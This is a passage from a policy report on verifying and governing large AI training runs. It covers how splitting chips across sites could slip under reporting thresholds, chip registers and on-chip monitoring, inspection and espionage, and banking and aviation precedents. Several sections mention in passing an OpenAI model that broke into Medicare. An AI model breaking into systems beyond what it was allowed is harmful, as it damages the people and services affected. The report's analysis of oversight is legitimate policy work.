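Distributed training is a more serious difficulty. At the same speed as before, a developer could complete the larger example run, of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, in 180 days with about 19,300 chips. If it divided them among 20 sites, each would have fewer than 1,000 chips and draw less than 1.5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. The sites would have to exchange updates over slower connections, which has made wide distribution less efficient, but better methods are reducing this inefficiency. Belfield concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if distributed training advanced.

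Even in one building, 19,300 of these chips would have a rated speed of only 1.9 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the 10^20 at which Biden's order required companies to report a cluster. The developer could therefore have completed the run in half a year without reporting the cluster. A register could partly solve this by counting all the chips that a company owns or rents, wherever they are. Because a company might rent 2,000 chips from each of ten cloud providers, the providers would have to share customer records with an authority that could add up each company's chips.

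### How ready are the methods?

Most of the methods that governments could use today give only partial assurance. The table's readiness entries for the older methods follow the assessment by Erben and colleagues.

| Method | Can it test a declared run? | Can it find a hidden run? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates of computation | Yes, roughly | No | Usable now where a regulator can demand documents |
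| Cloud companies' records | Yes, as an upper limit | Partly | Technically feasible; needs new law or consent, often abroad |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | No | Partly | Practical, with banking as a model; needs international cooperation |
| Maps, satellites and electricity data | No | Finds large sites, not runs | Usable now; less useful for small or scattered sites |
| Test scores | Roughly | Sometimes | Possible now for models that inspectors can use |
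| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Legal protection exists in some places; results depend on luck |
| Audited logs of all computation | Yes | Within the data centres that auditors can see | Detailed proposal from November 2026 |
| Chip register | No | Shows missing hardware | Proposed; older chips are a gap |
| Monitoring built into chips | Yes | Yes, if nearly all chips have it | The technology was not available in 2025 |

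The last method is the most ambitious. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect traces from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's records of the run. They could also repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it produced the recorded result. Belfield describes a simpler check in which an auditor sends random chips a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip was free but nothing about the model.

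These ideas could give much stronger evidence than paperwork, but they would require chipmakers to change their products and governments to trust the result. China would have reason to distrust American chips with a monitoring function, and the United States would have reason to worry that a hostile state could tamper with them. Older chips without the function would also remain in use for years.

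### Would checks become espionage?

A foreign inspector in a data centre might learn how a company arranges its chips, which could help a competitor. Even a list of data centre locations would help a thief decide where to look. Security at AI companies was poor when Belfield wrote. He reported that none had reached the third level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal groups or dishonest employees.

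Other treaties have reduced this problem without solving it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers before inspectors arrive, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address their concerns another way. For a training run, a domestic auditor could examine the full logs and give foreign inspectors only the totals and the answers to agreed questions. The inspectors would have to trust the auditor, which is easy enough between the United States and Britain but difficult between the United States and China.

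States can use satellites and electricity data to monitor data centres without being given access, but the observed state may regard this as spying. Erben and colleagues would reserve such unilateral monitoring for high-risk developers suspected of persistent fraud. That advice is unrealistic for rival states, because their intelligence services surely watch each other's large data centres already. A register would let those services compare declared training runs with their own findings. If China declared three large runs and American analysts could see five suitable sites, they could ask about the difference, although some of the sites might be running models for customers instead of training them.

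### Is an unverified register worth having?

The obvious objection is that only honest developers would register their training runs. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, made a similar complaint about the Paris Call. He supported its contents but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

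The registration of space objects is a more encouraging example. Under a convention in force since 1976, each member state keeps a register of the objects it launches and gives the United Nations each object's launch date, basic orbit and general function. States often describe military satellites vaguely, and the UN has no inspectors to check the descriptions, but the register is still useful for working out which state is responsible for an object. However, other countries can observe much less of a training run than of a satellite, which they can track themselves.

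An unverified register's value therefore depends on how states use it. If Britain only wants to know whom to call about an American run, a truthful entry helps and the developer has little reason to lie. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of their runs, each would have a strong reason to hide one, and an unverified register could be worse than none because the more honest side would fall behind. Enforcing a limit through a register would require audited logs, a good inventory of the chips and probably better hardware than exists today.

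States could start with the easier purpose, as long as each entry showed how thoroughly it had been checked. One mark could mean that the figure came only from the developer, another that several estimates agreed, and a third that a cloud company or auditor had confirmed it. Almost every entry would have the lowest mark at first, but governments would know how much they could rely on each one.

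## How could rules agreed by a few states reach the others?

When rules written by a few governments have spread, it has usually been because those governments controlled something others needed. Foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London, and foreign airlines wanted to land in the United States. AI offers governments similar leverage, mainly through access to large markets and the supply of advanced chips. But the United States holds much of that leverage, and its government objects to global rules. Organisations open to every country have very little.

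### Start with the few or with everyone?

The best argument for starting with the states that host frontier developers is that they have most of the hardware. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel on AI's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two would cover about 90% of that capacity, while all the other countries together have only about 10%.

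Host governments also have more expertise and can move faster, as the joint American and British tests of 2024 showed. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the proposal self-serving but worth taking up. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* doubts that the group would hold together, because Washington has acted alone against AI companies and the Europeans have their own rules.

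Some people would rather start without either superpower. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa where speakers hoped countries such as Canada could form a new authority over AI companies. One policy adviser there conceded that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, because the country doesn't have the right chips.

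One argument for including every country from the start is that the rules would be more legitimate. Australia had no say in the rules under which OpenAI trained the model that broke into Medicare. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the G7 meeting as heads of state and technology executives at a table while the rest of the world looked on. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposes starting from scientific findings that all countries can examine and linking the Network's testing to the UN panel. Countries are also more likely to enforce a rule they helped write.

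The other argument is that if only a few states regulate training, a company could build its next data centre somewhere else. How much this would help the company depends on the rule. If the rule applies to computers in a country, the company can escape it by moving the computers. If it applies to companies based there, the company would have to move its headquarters and probably many of its staff. A rule that sets conditions for selling a model applies wherever the developer trained it, but doesn't cover models that nobody sells.

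A small group of states can therefore write a rule without losing control of its developers, as long as the rule doesn't depend only on where the chips are. Legitimacy is harder to add later, because countries that join will want to change what the founders agreed.

### The form that 25 organisations filled in

The G7 already has a common disclosure form for AI developers. It grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan began as G7 president in 2023 and which also led to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, tested the form with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists risk assessment, risk management, incident reporting and information sharing among the form's subjects. Companies answer mostly in their own words, explaining for example how they define and classify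 risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Thirteen companies, seven Japanese and six American, promised to take part at the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. The OECD received 25 reports in the first round. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* gives the same total for 4 May 2026, so few, if any, organisations seem to have joined since.

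The reports let readers compare procedures, such as whether two companies invite outsiders to attack their models or have a plan for incidents, but they are much less useful for comparing how dangerous the models are. A telephone company with a customer-service model and a frontier developer could both truthfully answer that they test for cyber risks before release, and neither has to give a test score or the size of a training run. The OECD doesn't vouch for the answers, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement or certification.

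The OECD's 2025 review, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Few companies beyond some of the largest used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content. These findings rely on companies' own reports, which were voluntary, so the companies with the least to show could choose not to report.

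A revised form followed in May 2026, which OECD (2026) describes as streamlined, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized enterprises. That may well bring in more reports, but hardly any small company trains a frontier model. According to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts a month later. The form is still somewhat useful as a starting point, because the largest American developers know it and the OECD has a place to publish the answers. Governments could add a short annex asking frontier developers for a range for training computation and the date a run should end. They would also need to give companies a reason to complete it, since companies currently face no consequences for ignoring the form.

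### A United Nations forum and a Shanghai organisation

The UN has separated the science of AI from the politics. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate, with Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In its first report, the panel warned that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear, because it could be too late if they wait. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work.

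Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, along with companies, scientists and campaign groups. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computers and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. That priority is reasonable for a government whose schools and hospitals have little access to AI. It also suggests that much of a negotiation among all 193 states would be about matters other than frontier training runs.

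The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. It can't bind anyone, and the United States sent working-level officials. One speaker in a later discussion among policy experts thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate bodies that already exist.

China supports a central role for the UN but has also founded its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. According to Fudan University,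 Brunei, Vietnam, Iran and at least four other countries signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 36.

No Western country had joined the organisation by late July. Speakers at the experts' discussion said it was more about optics than clear commitments, and thought China had done more for other countries' abilities by releasing open models. Still, if China and the United States ever agreed on a common report for dangerous incidents, the organisation could take that report to governments that are wary of anything from Washington. China has kept the option of such an agreement open, since its foreign ministry also calls the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

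### Britain's compact and the American objection

Britain wants to use the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on global AI standards. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drafted principles that each country then put into effect itself.

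On 30 November Burnham gave MPs more detail about what he calls the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four aims:

- People can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

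The second and third aims come closest to a register of training runs, though none of the aims mentions one. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, but Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he told MPs the world couldn't wait that long to act. Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, so they would be about four times bigger by the summit.

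The American government thinks the whole approach is wrong. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, he argued that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem" (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). On this view, each country should decide for itself, and a health regulator should deal with medical AI and a transport regulator with self-driving cars, because a new AI authority would duplicate their work and delay useful products.

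G20 ministers endorsed an American text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the principles, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, governments should apply rules sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the harm caused by delay. The principles are not binding. China, Russia and the EU supported them, but South Africa probably had no say, because the United States had excluded it from every G20 meeting during the American presidency of the group.

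Critics point out that this position suits American companies. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* argues that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. The position has some merit, because a medical regulator knows more about the risks of a diagnostic tool than a new AI office would. It works less well for a model like the one that broke into Medicare, which was not a product in any sector. The American government halted access to two Anthropic models in June and demanded incident reports in October, so it plainly thinks some AI risks need a special response. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns.

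The two positions may be closer than they sound. The G20 ministers' statement leaves room for new rules on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". Britain could argue that loss of control is one of these, and could leave the work to existing safety institutes rather than a new regulator. Burnham would have to give up the idea of a single set of rules, or at least limit it to a few points such as incident reports.

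As of early December 2026, the G20 leaders were due to consider the Carolina Principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain might go ahead without the United States, as the G20 did in 2025 when it adopted its leaders' declaration without American support (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). A compact of that kind would leave out the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power.

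Britain also has little to bargain with, because it can't make compliance a condition for selling a model there until it has its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it passes one.

### Basel: a rule that spread without a treaty

In June 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed in the middle of its currency trades and left foreign banks unpaid. The central bank governors of ten large economies responded by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its first major rule, in 1988, called for international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, but only $4 for every $100 of home mortgages, because mortgages counted at half their value.

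The committee has no legal power, and its members signed no treaty. The United States and Britain gave the rule its initial force by announcing a common capital standard in January 1987, which other countries' banks might have had to meet in New York and London. Japan, whose banks held relatively little capital, soon joined the talks, and the committee agreed on its rule in 1988. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, each through its own law, although most had no seat on the committee. A bank from a country with weaker rules risked higher borrowing costs and closer questioning abroad.

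This is perhaps the most encouraging precedent for AI, because it began with two governments and a single number. It also supports the argument in the *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, that countries can make their rules work together without adopting the same regulatory model.

However, the Basel Committee has little leverage over its most powerful members. In 2014 its reviewers rated the EU's version of a later capital rule "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU faced no penalty. Both the EU and the United States missed the January 2023 deadline for the final part of the post-crisis rules.

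### The Financial Action Task Force: reviews and lists

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members and now has about 40, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies. Experts from other countries visit a member, check its laws and judge whether they work in practice. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If it fails to, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. The FATF calls on members to take countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea.

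Private banks do most of the punishing, by asking more questions about payments from a listed country or by no longer handling them. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its economic output. The United Arab Emirates, now a favoured site for large AI data centres, was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its controls to get off it.

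Governments sometimes pass the required laws but do little to enforce them. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still had trouble using them effectively. Under an AI equivalent, a country could likewise legally require developers to register training runs but never check whether they do.

### ICAO: a treaty that needed help

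International aviation rules included almost every state from the start. In 1944, fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 members. ICAO's council adopts technical standards as annexes to the treaty, so it can update them without asking every parliament to ratify a new text. A state that can't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. A state that meets the standards can expect others to recognise its pilots' licences and its aircraft's safety certificates.

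Finlay credits ICAO with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. But the treaty had no compulsory safety audits for its first half-century. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, American officials began to check whether other governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. ICAO's mandatory audits followed in 1999. Airlines from a country that fails the American check can't add flights to the United States. After the United States downgraded Mexico in May 2021, for example, Mexican airlines couldn't add American routes until September 2023.

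So even the most universal of the three systems depended on pressure from a large market to get countries to follow its standards. But the treaty made that pressure easier to accept, because the United States was judging other countries by standards they had agreed to.

### What could play the same part in AI?

| Body | What a country or its companies could lose | Who could take it away | Nearest equivalent in AI |
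|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Banking business in major financial centres | Host regulators, lenders | The right to sell models in a large market |
| FATF | Easy payments and foreign investment | Private banks | Chips and rented computing power |
| ICAO | New air routes | Governments that admit foreign airlines | Access to other countries' models and markets |

OpenAI uses the EU's four risk categories, which suggests that market access already has some effect. But Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and developers can release a product later in Europe than elsewhere, or not release it there at all.

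Chips are a stronger lever against countries that want to host large data centres. American companies design most of the advanced ones, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that make them. The governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could let a data centre buy chips only if its operator reported large training runs. The Biden administration's last chip rule, in January 2025, would have attached security conditions to many large exports, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. More recently, the United States has gathered 24 signatories in Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It plans a pilot in Panama that would record where shipments come from, and a similar system could also help fill a chip register. According to participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise, many signatories want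 reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, so that access may also provide leverage.

States could also create a grey list for training runs. If a country hosted large data centres but didn't require developers to report their runs, reviewers could add it to the list. Chipmakers and cloud companies would then have to check customers in that country more closely, as banks do with payments involving grey-listed countries.

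None of this would work well against the two countries that matter most. China already can't buy the best American chips, so a threat to withhold them has little force left. It might even refuse a safety rule because it suspected another attempt to hold back its industry. The United States controls much of the chip supply, and other governments can put pressure on it mainly through their markets. The precedents are therefore a much better guide to how a rule could spread from these two countries to the rest of the world than to how other governments could get either of them to adopt one.

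Another banking principle would suit unreleased models. Since 1992 the Basel Committee has expected a bank's home regulator to supervise the whole international group, and a host country may turn away a bank whose home regulator doesn't, because trouble elsewhere in the group could reach the local branch. The EU could likewise let a company sell any AI model in Europe only if it reported all its large training runs, including those for models it never meant to release. This rule would probably have covered the Medicare model if its training run was large enough. The rule would need a new European law, and the American government would very likely treat it as a trade dispute.
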